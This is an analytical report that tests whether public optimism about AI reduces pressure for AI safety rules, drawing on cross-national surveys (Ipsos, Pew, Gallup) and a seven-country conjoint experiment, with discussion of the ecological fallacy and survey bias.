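# Does Public Optimism About AI Weaken Domestic Pressure for Safety Measures?

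## The claim and how it can be tested

Public optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the share of people in a country who expect AI to bring more good than harm, measured by a named survey question. The share differs widely between countries. Officials and campaigners often assume that this difference matters for safety because a hopeful public asks less of its government, which then asks less of the companies that build and sell AI. The weakening claim is that public optimism about AI reduces domestic pressure for safety measures. "Safety measures" are binding and voluntary requirements that aim to prevent harm from AI, such as testing, incident reporting, licensing, liability and limits on use.

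A comparison of China and the United States makes the claim look doubtful. In survey figures that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published in 2025, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, as Bove reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026). Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a newer survey of 32 countries, found a similar regional divide. People in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous about it. Yet China has more AI rules at the national level than the United States, the opposite of what we would expect if optimism weakened regulation. China has no single comprehensive AI law, but it has binding measures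 for particular uses, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), synthetic media, generative AI, the labelling of AI-made content, ethics and human-like AI services. The rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported in June 2026.

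The contrast between the United States and China needs some care, because American states also pass AI laws and the number of rules is a poor measure of safety. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that China's earlier regulations dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data protection. A rule about permissible content may do little to stop a dangerous system from reaching the market.

People who want opposite things from AI policy share the belief that public feeling about AI affects law. Bove took the figures for China and the United States from a Davos talk by David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, who wants fewer rules. Sacks cited the gap between the two countries, warned of a "fit of pessimism", and worried that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race with China. This is the weakening claim in reverse, since it links pessimism with heavy regulation. *Extinction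 risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay from the safety camp that favors more rules, urges campaigners to build "public pressure that shifts political will".

### Mood, demand, salience and pressure

Much of the confusion about the claim comes from treating four different things as one. Mood is how people feel about AI overall, and public optimism is one measure of it. Demand for rules is how much people say they want AI regulated, and how strictly. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Political pressure is demand that has consequences for politicians or firms that ignore it, through votes, protests, lawsuits or lost customers.

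A voter might enjoy using a chatbot, tell a pollster that powerful AI systems should pass a government test before release, and then vote based only on rents. She is hopeful about AI and strongly supports rules for it. But the issue has low salience for her, so she puts no pressure on anyone, and a candidate can oppose testing without losing her vote.

Surveys measure mood and demand fairly easily, salience less often, and pressure hardly at all. In the United States, 41% of respondents said that federal AI regulation will not go far enough and 27% that it will go too far, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical report on AI. More than a third were unsure. These figures measure demand, but they don't show how many of the 41% would change their vote over the issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which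 draws on surveys in five countries, treats salience as what is missing. It argues that campaigns about everyday concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health can raise the salience of AI and so create "policy demand", which is close to pressure in the sense used above.

### The chain of four links

With those terms in place, the weakening claim becomes a causal chain:

1. Optimism lowers risk perception: people who expect good things from AI judge it less dangerous.
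2. Lower perceived risk lowers demand for rules.
3. Lower demand for rules lowers political pressure.
4. Lower political pressure yields weaker rules, faster deployment and higher incident tolerance, meaning that the public and its regulators accept more harm or failure before they restrict the technology.

Each link implies a prediction that could turn out false. One link is that optimism about AI lowers perceived risk. Psychologists have reason to expect this because of the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge risks and benefits from one overall feeling. The link would be false if hopeful people rated the dangers of AI as highly as gloomy people do, and there are signs that hope and worry coexist. Ipsos found excitement and nervousness about AI almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare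 and colleagues, 2025) cites an American survey from January 2023 in which the largest group, 46%, expected AI to do equal amounts of harm and good. Hopeful people might still be less worried on average, so these mixed feelings don't refute the link. But they suggest that a question about benefits and drawbacks only roughly measures how much danger people see.

The claim assumes that perceived risk leads people to demand rules for AI. That assumption would be wrong if people who see little danger wanted rules as much as everyone else. So far, the evidence supports it among individuals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who perceived AI as a high risk supported regulating it more.

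Researchers can test the link between demand and pressure by looking for cases where the two don't match, either wide demand that politicians can ignore without consequence or strong pressure without wide demand. The essay on extinction risk describes a case of influence that hardly depended on mass demand, in which a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly.

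Strict rules in a country with little public pressure would be evidence against the final step, as would lax rules in a country with strong pressure. The three outcomes in that step need separate tests because a government could write strict laws and still let companies deploy quickly, or write few laws and then shut a service down after one bad accident.

The effect of optimism shrinks at each link in a chain like this. If each of the four links passed on half of the change that reached it, the rules would reflect only a sixteenth of a change in optimism. So the claim could be true at every step and still matter little. But evidence against one link would rule out only this route. Optimism might still affect the rules in another way, for instance if hopeful customers buy AI products early and so help create an industry large enough to lobby.

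### Rival views

People who are optimistic about AI may also want it regulated, just as frequent flyers do not ask for fewer aircraft inspections. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes publics in a nine-country survey who use the technology, see its benefits and want regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulating AI was highest in China, where people are very hopeful about AI, and in the United Kingdom and the United States, where they are much warier. These findings count against the claim that optimism weakens pressure for safety measures, but less than they seem to, because nearly everyone agrees that AI "requires regulation" when a pollster asks in general terms. The claim requires only that optimists want weaker rules than pessimists do, or care less about getting them, and either could be true even if a large majority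 of optimists support regulation.

A more cynical view holds that governments and firms decide technology rules and that the public mostly has little influence. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that governments have been pushing for lighter AI rules, while citizens in six countries are far less keen. Lawfare describes a similar shift among the G7 governments, which scaled back their talk of safety in favour of prosperity. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise find that the main regulatory models don't match what citizens prefer, especially in the United States. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes a theory of when this happens from a 2011 book by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". On issues that few voters follow, firms largely get the rules they want.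 Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, judged that such quiet politics was still thriving a decade later. Under his theory, optimism could still weaken pressure for safety measures if contented people pay less attention, because firms benefit when an issue stays quiet.

Regulation may also cause optimism, because people who trust their government to keep AI in check have a reason to feel hopeful about it. Stanford HAI's figures are consistent with this. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, while the average is 54% and Singapore's share is 81%. Rules can also affect demand for regulation. In the thermostatic model of public opinion, people ask for less policy once they have more of it, so weak demand could be a sign that strict rules already exist. But some people may be optimistic about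 AI without trusting institutions. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes a "stewardship" pathway, in which people like AI because they trust institutions to govern it, from a "substitution" pathway, in which they like AI because they distrust human institutions and see machines as a cleaner alternative. The two cannot be separated using the paper's survey data. Comparing optimism before and after rules are introduced would help. If trusted rules produce optimism, it should rise after they arrive, and optimism that was already high beforehand needs another explanation.

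The last objection accepts the whole chain but disputes its importance, because misdirected fear can lead to bad rules. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, take cues from what others seem to believe, and keep their doubts to themselves to avoid disapproval. Each expression of alarm then makes the next more plausible, until legislators respond to a minor risk with wasteful or even harmful law. The paper's cases include the toxic-waste scare at Love Canal in New York State and the panic over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. If AI worry works like this, a calmer public might get better rules, and less pressure would not mean less safety. But the paper also credits alarm campaigns with overcoming public apathy about real, neglected problems. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*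 (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2009) adds that judging danger by remembered examples can push people towards action or inaction, depending on whether relevant events come to mind. People could therefore fear a technology too little, as easily as too much, if it has not yet had a memorable disaster.

### Why country averages can mislead

The figures for China and the United States are national averages, but the first two links of the chain are about individuals. Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages is risky. Suppose two countries have 100 inhabitants each, and everyone is either an optimist or a pessimist about AI.

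| | Optimists who want strict rules | Pessimists who want strict rules | All who want strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 56 of 80 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 74 of 100 |
| Country B | 16 of 40 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 52 of 100 |

Country A has twice the share of AI optimists that Country B has, and more of its people want strict rules (74% against 52%). Within each country, however, optimists are 20 percentage points less likely than pessimists to want strict rules, as we would expect if optimism weakens demand for them. The national averages hide this pattern because something else, perhaps greater faith that the state will enforce its rules, raises demand in Country A by 30 points among optimists and pessimists alike. Comparing only the averages would therefore wrongly suggest that optimism raises demand for rules.

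Suppose optimism in Country B rises from 40% to 80%, nothing else changes, and the gap between optimists and pessimists really is an effect of mood. The share of people who want strict rules is then 40% of 80 plus 60% of 20, or 32 + 12 = 44. Demand falls from 52% to 44%, whereas the comparison with Country A suggested it would rise to 74%. In general, the change in demand equals the change in the share of optimists multiplied by the gap between optimists and pessimists, which here is 0.40 × (−0.20) = −0.08. The effect can be modest, since doubling the share of optimists lowered demand by only 8 points.

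The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from group averages. The classic treatment is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). In real data, the pattern across groups can even be the opposite of the pattern across individuals. *Mind the level* discusses a study in which more religious nations were less satisfied with life (a correlation of −0.50), whereas pooled studies of individuals found that religious people were more satisfied.

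Attitudes to AI present a similar puzzle. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In most settings, people who think that science and technology improve the world also rate AI more favourably. But when the countries are sorted into three groups by their values, the group with the least faith in science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) rates AI most favourably. In that group, 65.7% of those with an opinion call AI good, compared with 61.0% in a group that includes Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States. More people in the first group had never heard of AI, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt, and the percentages exclude them, which may explain part of the difference.

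China's many AI rules do not show that hopeful Chinese people want strict regulation. Likewise, a survey finding that optimists want weaker rules would not show how the law changes when a whole country grows hopeful. Evidence about individuals can test whether optimism affects demand for rules, but testing whether that demand affects the rules themselves requires comparing governments, or one government over time.

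### Choosing the cases

To test those later links, it helps to compare countries that combine public mood and AI rules in different ways. The European Union fits the claim that optimism weakens pressure for safety measures, since it has a comparatively wary public and a comprehensive AI law. India also fits, since its public is more hopeful and its government has preferred lighter regulation. The claim does not predict China, which has a hopeful public and many national rules, or the United States, which has a worried public and little federal law. South Korea has a general AI law and a public that is neither as hopeful as China's nor as worried as America's.

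China's case shows that public optimism is not enough to prevent AI rules, and the United States' case shows that worry is not enough to produce them, but public mood could still affect regulation in both countries. China might regulate AI even more strictly if its citizens feared it. It is also a one-party state, where the public cannot exert pressure through competitive elections, so demand for rules may turn into pressure quite differently there. Because there are so few countries to compare and they differ in so many ways, the details of how each law came about are stronger evidence than the number of countries that fit the claim.

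AI is also young, and most of its accidents and laws are recent, so older technologies offer longer records. Nuclear power began amid enthusiasm and then had serious accidents, so researchers can track public mood and regulation in the same country over decades. Lundgren and Tallberg liken public responses to AI to those on nuclear energy, where views on regulation have been sensitive to perceived risk and striking events. Genetically modified food reached Americans and Europeans at about the same time and met very different receptions, which allows a comparison of how different publics respond to the same technology. Driverless cars are newer, but they have already killed people on public roads, and the reactions of regulators and the public are direct evidence of incident tolerance, the outcome in the chain that is hardest to measure with opinion surveys.

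## What people in thirty countries say about AI

Most figures on public optimism come from a few international surveys, which disagree about whether hope or worry is more common. The polling company Ipsos (2026) asks people whether they agree with several statements, including that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks and that these products and services make them nervous. The first statement comes closest to measuring public optimism. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results from the survey's 2025 round.

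The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers from 25 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covers 37 countries. Gallup, another American pollster, also published a 37-country survey in September 2026, which *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (GZERO Media, 2026) describes as a joint project with Microsoft. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked about trust in AI and its use at work.

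| Survey | Date | Sample | What it asks | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2025 | March–April 2025 | 23,216 adults, 30 countries | Agree or disagree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 59% agree |
| Ipsos 2026 | March–April 2026 | 23,532 adults, 32 countries | Agree or disagree with similar statements | Excitement and nervousness almost equal |
| Pew 2025 | January–June 2025 | 33,356 adults, 25 countries | Excited, concerned or both equally | Medians: 16% excited, 34% concerned, 42% both |
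| Pew 2026 | Published September 2026 | 37 countries | Excited or concerned; effects on jobs and inequality | Concern ahead in most countries |
| Gallup | Published September 2026 | 37 countries | Positive and negative feelings about AI | Positive feelings ahead in 34 countries |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Published 2025 | 48,340 people, 47 countries | Trust in AI and use of it at work | 53% trust AI at work |

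### Why Gallup finds more hope than Pew

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumber negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Pew's results are more negative. In its 2025 survey, excitement was ahead of concern only in Israel and South Korea. In 2026, excitement also led in Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh, but concern was still ahead in most countries, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey.

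Much of the difference probably comes from Pew's middle answer. In 15 of the 25 countries in 2025, "both equally" was the most popular choice. In Germany, 29% were mainly concerned, 17% mainly excited and 53% both equally. If Pew had made everyone choose one or the other, excitement would have come out ahead in Germany if it had gained at least 33 of those 53 points, a little over 60% of the middle group. In India, a bare majority of the middle group would have been enough. So in most countries, Pew's question doesn't show whether people would call themselves positive or negative overall.

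In the United States, 50% were mainly concerned, while the excited and the undecided together made up 48%, so concern would have stayed ahead even if everyone in the middle had chosen excitement. The same is true of Italy and Brazil, but by a single point. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of Americans and found negative views ahead in all five, although the wording changed the size of the gap. Roser also noted that when a middle answer was offered, only 9% of Americans chose the positive answer, in Gallup's survey and in Pew's alike. This suggests that the design of the question matters more than which company asks it.

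The two questions also differ in subject, because Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI in *daily life*. A person could tell Gallup that they like the AI tools they have and still dislike how quickly AI is spreading into everything else. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found a similar pattern among countries, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

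The choice of survey therefore changes which countries count as optimistic. France looks mildly worried in Pew's data, with 35% concerned and 15% excited, but half of respondents chose neither. Contrasts between a very hopeful country and a very worried one are more likely to hold when the question changes than claims about the many countries in between.

### Hope and worry in the same people

Excitement and nervousness about AI can both be common in the same country. In the 2026 survey by Ipsos, 79% of Indians said AI products excited them, among the highest shares in the survey, and 63% said AI products made them nervous, almost the same as the 64% in the United States. Averaged over the 32 countries surveyed, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be excited (56%) and also the most likely to be nervous (52%).

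Hope and worry can also grow together. Stanford HAI reports that between 2024 and 2025, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, while the share who felt nervous rose to 52%. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points, the largest increase of any country, but excitement also rose by two points. In China and Indonesia, where excitement was highest in 2025, fewer than half of respondents were nervous. The first link in the chain, from optimism to lower perceived risk, therefore looks weaker in India than in China or Indonesia.

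General questions about people's mood towards AI can miss specific fears. In Pew's 2025 survey, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, 16%, and excitement still exceeded concern there in 2026. But in the same 2026 survey, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share of any country, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, according to АПН. Americans, who are far gloomier about AI in general, came third on jobs with 71%, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

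*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) uses data from the 2024 International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in 29 countries about particular uses of technology instead of AI as a whole. About six in ten worried that AI would take over many human jobs, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. People in the Philippines were the most worried on every measure, although people in neighbouring Southeast Asian countries are among the most optimistic in the Ipsos surveys. Americans worried more than average about jobs but were close to average on robot surgery. Since safety measures are usually about particular uses, such answers may predict demand for them better than overall mood does.

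### Do hopeful countries want fewer rules?

General questions about rules help little here because most people give the same answer. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% agreed that products should have to disclose their use of AI, and people held that view across all 30 countries.

Asking people to choose between innovation and regulation is a better test. In a poll for Google in September and October 2025, Ipsos (2026) asked about 21,000 adults in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science and other fields through AI innovation or to use regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Fifty-eight percent chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. Seventeen of those countries were also in Pew's 2025 survey, so we can check whether people in the more worried countries chose regulation more often. The table also shows the share of people who trust their own country to regulate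 AI, according to Pew and to Ipsos.

| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Regulation before innovation (Ipsos for Google) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50% | 48% | 37% | 50% |
| United States | 50% | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| Australia | 49% | 48% | 65% | 46% |
| Brazil | 48% | 38% | 36% | 48% |
| Canada | 45% | 48% | 64% | 40% |
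| Argentina | 39% | 32% | 33% | 61% |
| Spain | 39% | 46% | 55% | 55% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 57% | 39% |
| Poland | 37% | 33% | 53% | 61% |
| France | 35% | 35% | 47% | 42% |
| Mexico | 35% | 34% | 50% | 67% |
| South Africa | 30% | 53% | 64% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 37% | 70% | 49% |
| Japan | 28% | 33% | 41% | 32% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 29% | 46% | not surveyed |
| India | 19% | 54% | 89% | 65% |
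| South Korea | 16% | 30% | 55% | 46% |

In the 17 countries, people tend to put regulation first more often where concern about AI is higher, as we would expect if optimism weakens pressure for safety measures. The rank correlation between concern and support for regulation is about 0.38, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. The squared differences add up to 502, so the result is 1 − 3,012/4,896. Ranking countries by the share of people who are mainly excited, instead of by concern, gives about −0.3, meaning that support for regulation tends to be lower where excitement is higher.

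The pattern is fragile, though. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still appear by chance in about one in eight samples of 17 countries. The result also depends heavily on whether India and South Africa are included. People in both countries are fairly unworried, yet they put regulation first more often than people in any other country in the table. Without these two countries, the correlation rises to 0.79. There is some reason to doubt the Indian figures, since fewer than half of the Indians Pew interviewed had heard even a little about AI, whereas Ipsos interviewed people online. But excluding both countries after seeing that they don't fit the pattern would bias the result.

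The question is also a poor measure of demand for safety measures. Someone who wants the government to test powerful AI systems but sees no reason to shield an industry from competition would have to choose innovation. Google, which sells AI, paid for the poll. Neither survey's published list of countries includes China, the most important example of a country with a hopeful public.

A separate 11-country survey from spring 2024 measured support for an independent AI authority, a topic closer to safety. Support was lowest in Italy and South Korea and highest in Britain. South Korea's result again fits the claim that a relaxed public asks for less, but Italy's does not, because Italians were among the most worried in Pew's data.

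Demand for regulation can also be weak because people have no opinion, rather than because they are content. In a survey covering all 50 US states, reproduced by Stanford HAI, 34% of people with a high-school education or less said federal AI regulation would not go far enough, compared with 46% of college graduates. The two groups were about equally likely to say it would go too far (27% and 26%), and the gap arose because the less educated group was more often unsure (38% against 28%). Age differences, however, did reflect opposition to regulation. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 51% thought regulation would not go far enough and 16% thought it would go too far, compared with 38% and 35% of those under 30. Older Americans are also more worried about AI, which fits the claim that optimism weakens pressure for safety measures, although they differ from the young in many other ways.

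### Trust in one's own government

In the 2025 Ipsos survey, trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly was highest in Singapore, followed by Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%). It was lowest in the United States, just below Japan (32%). The most trusting countries are also among the most optimistic about AI. This pattern isn't universal, since people in Japan have little trust in their government to regulate AI but are not especially worried about it.

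Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, those where more people were mainly concerned about AI tended to have fewer people who trusted their own country to regulate it (the rank correlation is about −0.44). Poushter and colleagues found the same pattern among individuals in 19 countries, where people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited and 16% of the concerned trusted their country. In Indonesia, where trust is high in every group, the gap was 12 points.

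Trust in the regulator could raise or lower demand for rules. People who trust it may see no need to press for more rules, in which case optimism would weaken pressure. Or they may want more regulation because they expect the government to regulate well, while people who distrust it may see new rules as pointless or as favoring insiders. India, which has high trust and the strongest preference for regulation in the table above, is consistent with the second possibility.

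Some of this trust has little to do with AI. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Pew asked the question in the United States in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. There, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. A change of government could change these figures even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

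The two surveys also disagree widely about which publics trust their government on AI. In Argentina, Ipsos found that 61% do, while Pew found 33%. In Canada, Ipsos found 40% and Pew 64%. Across the 21 countries they share, the rank correlation between the two surveys' trust figures is only about 0.19, even though both were conducted in the first half of 2025. Their questions did differ, as Ipsos asked whether people trust their government to regulate AI "responsibly" and Pew asked whether they trust their country to do so "effectively". Even so, an argument that depends on where a middling country ranks for trust is likely to conflict with another pollster's results.

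### How far to trust the country figures

The surveys disagree partly because they sample different people. Pew used samples meant to represent the whole adult population, telephoning people in 13 countries and interviewing them face to face in ten, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Online surveys miss people without internet access, which makes little difference in a rich country but can exclude much of the countryside in a poorer one. The Melbourne and KPMG study had this problem in Nigeria, where its respondents were more urban and better educated than the population. More than 80% of employees in its Nigerian and Indian samples said they used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Yet Stanford HAI notes that AI use rises with national income in data on whole populations. The Melbourne and KPMG study's high figures for use and trust in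 emerging economies may therefore describe a minority with good internet access.

Face-to-face surveys have a different weakness, which is that many respondents express no opinion. In India, Pew found that only 19% were concerned, but only 16% were excited and 39% were both, so about a quarter gave no answer. In Bangladesh, just 10% were mainly excited in 2026, and even fewer were mainly concerned. These results are weak evidence that either public is optimistic.

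Agreement bias is a further problem for the Ipsos statements. Some people agree with any statement they are given, and this is more common in some countries than in others. Suppose that in two countries half the people think AI does more good than harm, and half think companies should have to disclose their use of it. In the first country everyone answers sincerely, so both questions get 50%. In the second, a fifth of the people agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely, so both questions get 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The second country looks more optimistic and more supportive of disclosure, though opinion is the same in both. This bias would make hopeful countries appear to want more rules, which would wrongly count as evidence against the weakening claim. It could also inflate both excitement and nervousness, which may explain part of the Indian result. Questions that make people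 choose between two options, like Pew's or the one Ipsos asked for Google, largely avoid this bias.

Income is the most obvious confounder, a third factor that could link public mood about AI to demand for rules without either causing the other. Richer countries tend to be more worried about AI and to have stronger regulators and more experience of regulating technology. If Europeans worry more about AI than Indonesians and also have more rules for it, wealth might explain both. But income does not fully explain how people feel about AI, since Israel, Singapore and South Korea are rich and fairly hopeful, while Brazil is neither.

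Awareness of AI is another case where differences between countries are a poor guide to differences between people within them (the ecological fallacy). People in richer countries have heard much more about AI (the correlation with income per person is 0.81 in Pew's 2025 data) and worry more about it. But Poushter and colleagues found that within many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited than those who had heard a little. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

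Poorer countries also have younger populations, and the young are less worried, but this explains only a little of the difference in concern between countries. In Britain, 46% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, 15 points more than among those under 35. With the same age gap, a country where 20% of the population was under 35 instead of 50 or over would have national concern only 3 points lower (0.20 × 15), while Britain and Nigeria differ by 15 points. The Melbourne and KPMG study also found that differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education.

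Even sound national averages miss most of the variation in public opinion. Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between the 29 countries they studied account for about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, and differences between people in the same country for more than 93%. The averages may still matter politically, because a few percentage points can decide an election or a parliamentary majority.

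## Do people who like AI want weaker rules? A seven-country experiment

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It provides the broadest evidence on whether people who are hopeful about AI want weaker rules than people who are worried about it. Respondents in this conjoint experiment chose between proposals whose features varied at random. Even those who liked every kind of rule had to pick one, which avoids much of the trouble with asking whether AI "requires regulation".

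One of the choices looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents said which proposal they preferred and then rated each one from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. In all, they judged 256,302 proposals.

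Someone who picks Proposal 1 might like safety, government or national rules, and a single choice doesn't show which. The experiment separates these reasons by varying the features at random. Over thousands of pairs, safety appears equally often with governments and with firms, so the researchers can count how often people chose a proposal that aimed at safety, whatever else it contained. This share, called a marginal mean, would be 50% if the aim made no difference. Across the seven countries, it was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. This gap of 12 percentage points is roughly four times the gap between government and firms.

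These figures understate the preference a little. In three out of seven pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice, and those pairs pull the average towards 50%. For the overall figure to reach 56%, safety must have beaten innovation in about 61% of the pairs where the aims differed (3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × 61% ≈ 56%).

### Two measures that disagree about China

Before the experiment, respondents also said how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The table shows those answers alongside their choices in the experiment. The share choosing safety is a rough estimate, calculated with the method just described.

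| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Lead of safety over innovation (points) | Chose safety when the aims differed | Lead of government over firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 51% | 10.5 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 69% | 5.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 65% | 2.8 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 68% | 5.7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | 58% | −2.6 |
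| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | 62% | −3.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 53% | 1.6 |

China's high general support counts against the claim that optimism weakens pressure for safety, because its respondents were also the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Respondents' choices fit the claim much better, because the preference for safety was weakest in China and India and strongest in Britain and Germany. In China the preference was so small that it may be due to chance (p = 0.072, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if people there had no preference).

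The choices deserve more weight than the general question. Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every proposal, including those that favoured innovation, and Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this mainly to differences in how people use rating scales. Once they adjust for age, education, income and attitudes, China's lead in general support also disappears, leaving it 0.3 points below Britain and level with the United States. The other six countries rank in nearly the same order on both measures, with Britain at the top and India at the bottom.

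Among Chinese respondents, having the government rather than firms write the rules had about eight times the effect of choosing safety over innovation. Someone who agrees that AI requires regulation may just want the state to control it, and in this experiment "regulation" could also mean rules to promote innovation. High support for regulation in China is therefore weak evidence that people there want safety measures.

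Careless answers may also partly explain India's low figures, but they cannot explain most of the difference from Britain. The survey included an attention check, a question that told people to ignore its apparent subject and tick two particular boxes. 53% of Indians failed it, compared with only 31% of people in China. Careless answers pull ratings towards the middle of the scale and choices towards 50%. But even if every Indian who failed the check had chosen at random, safety's lead among the rest would be about 6 points (3.0 divided by 0.47), far below Britain's 22.

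Economic priorities, rather than optimism about AI, may explain the weak preference for safety in China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there care more about technology-driven growth because their countries are at an earlier stage of development. If so, the same economic hopes could make people both optimistic about AI and less keen on safety rules.

### Hopeful and worried people compared

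The survey also asked whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". This question comes close to measuring individual optimism. Respondents on the risk side preferred safety over innovation more strongly than those on the opportunity side. So did people who found AI's consequences unpredictable and people who expected it to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered these predictions in advance rather than picking them out afterwards from many comparisons.

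However, the comparison pools all seven countries, and China supplied many of the hopeful respondents, so part of the gap between hopeful and worried people may reflect differences between China and the other six countries. The experiment also randomised the proposals but not people's opinions of AI, so it cannot show that worry caused the preference.

The analysis of general support for regulation does compare people within the same country. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, about the same as the difference between people over 65 and people under 35. People who saw AI as neither were the least supportive, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Apathy therefore seems to reduce demand for rules more than optimism does. Perceived risk is also a poor predictor overall.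 Its simple correlation with support for regulation is only 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation between people.

Studies of a single country avoid the mixing problem. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others and estimates how a change in one would affect the rest. The belief that AI will make everyday life easier was the best predictor of whether Germans saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, but it explained none of the variation in whether they wanted legal requirements for AI. Ninety percent of respondents wanted such requirements, as did 73% of those who thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict.

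Hopeful people were as likely as others to want AI laws but less likely to want stricter ones, which gives the weakening claim some support. Among Germans who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier, 39% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 26% of those who strongly agreed. The gap is modest. If a fifth of Germans moved from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the model is right about cause and effect, the share wanting stricter rules would fall by less than 3 points (0.20 × 13).

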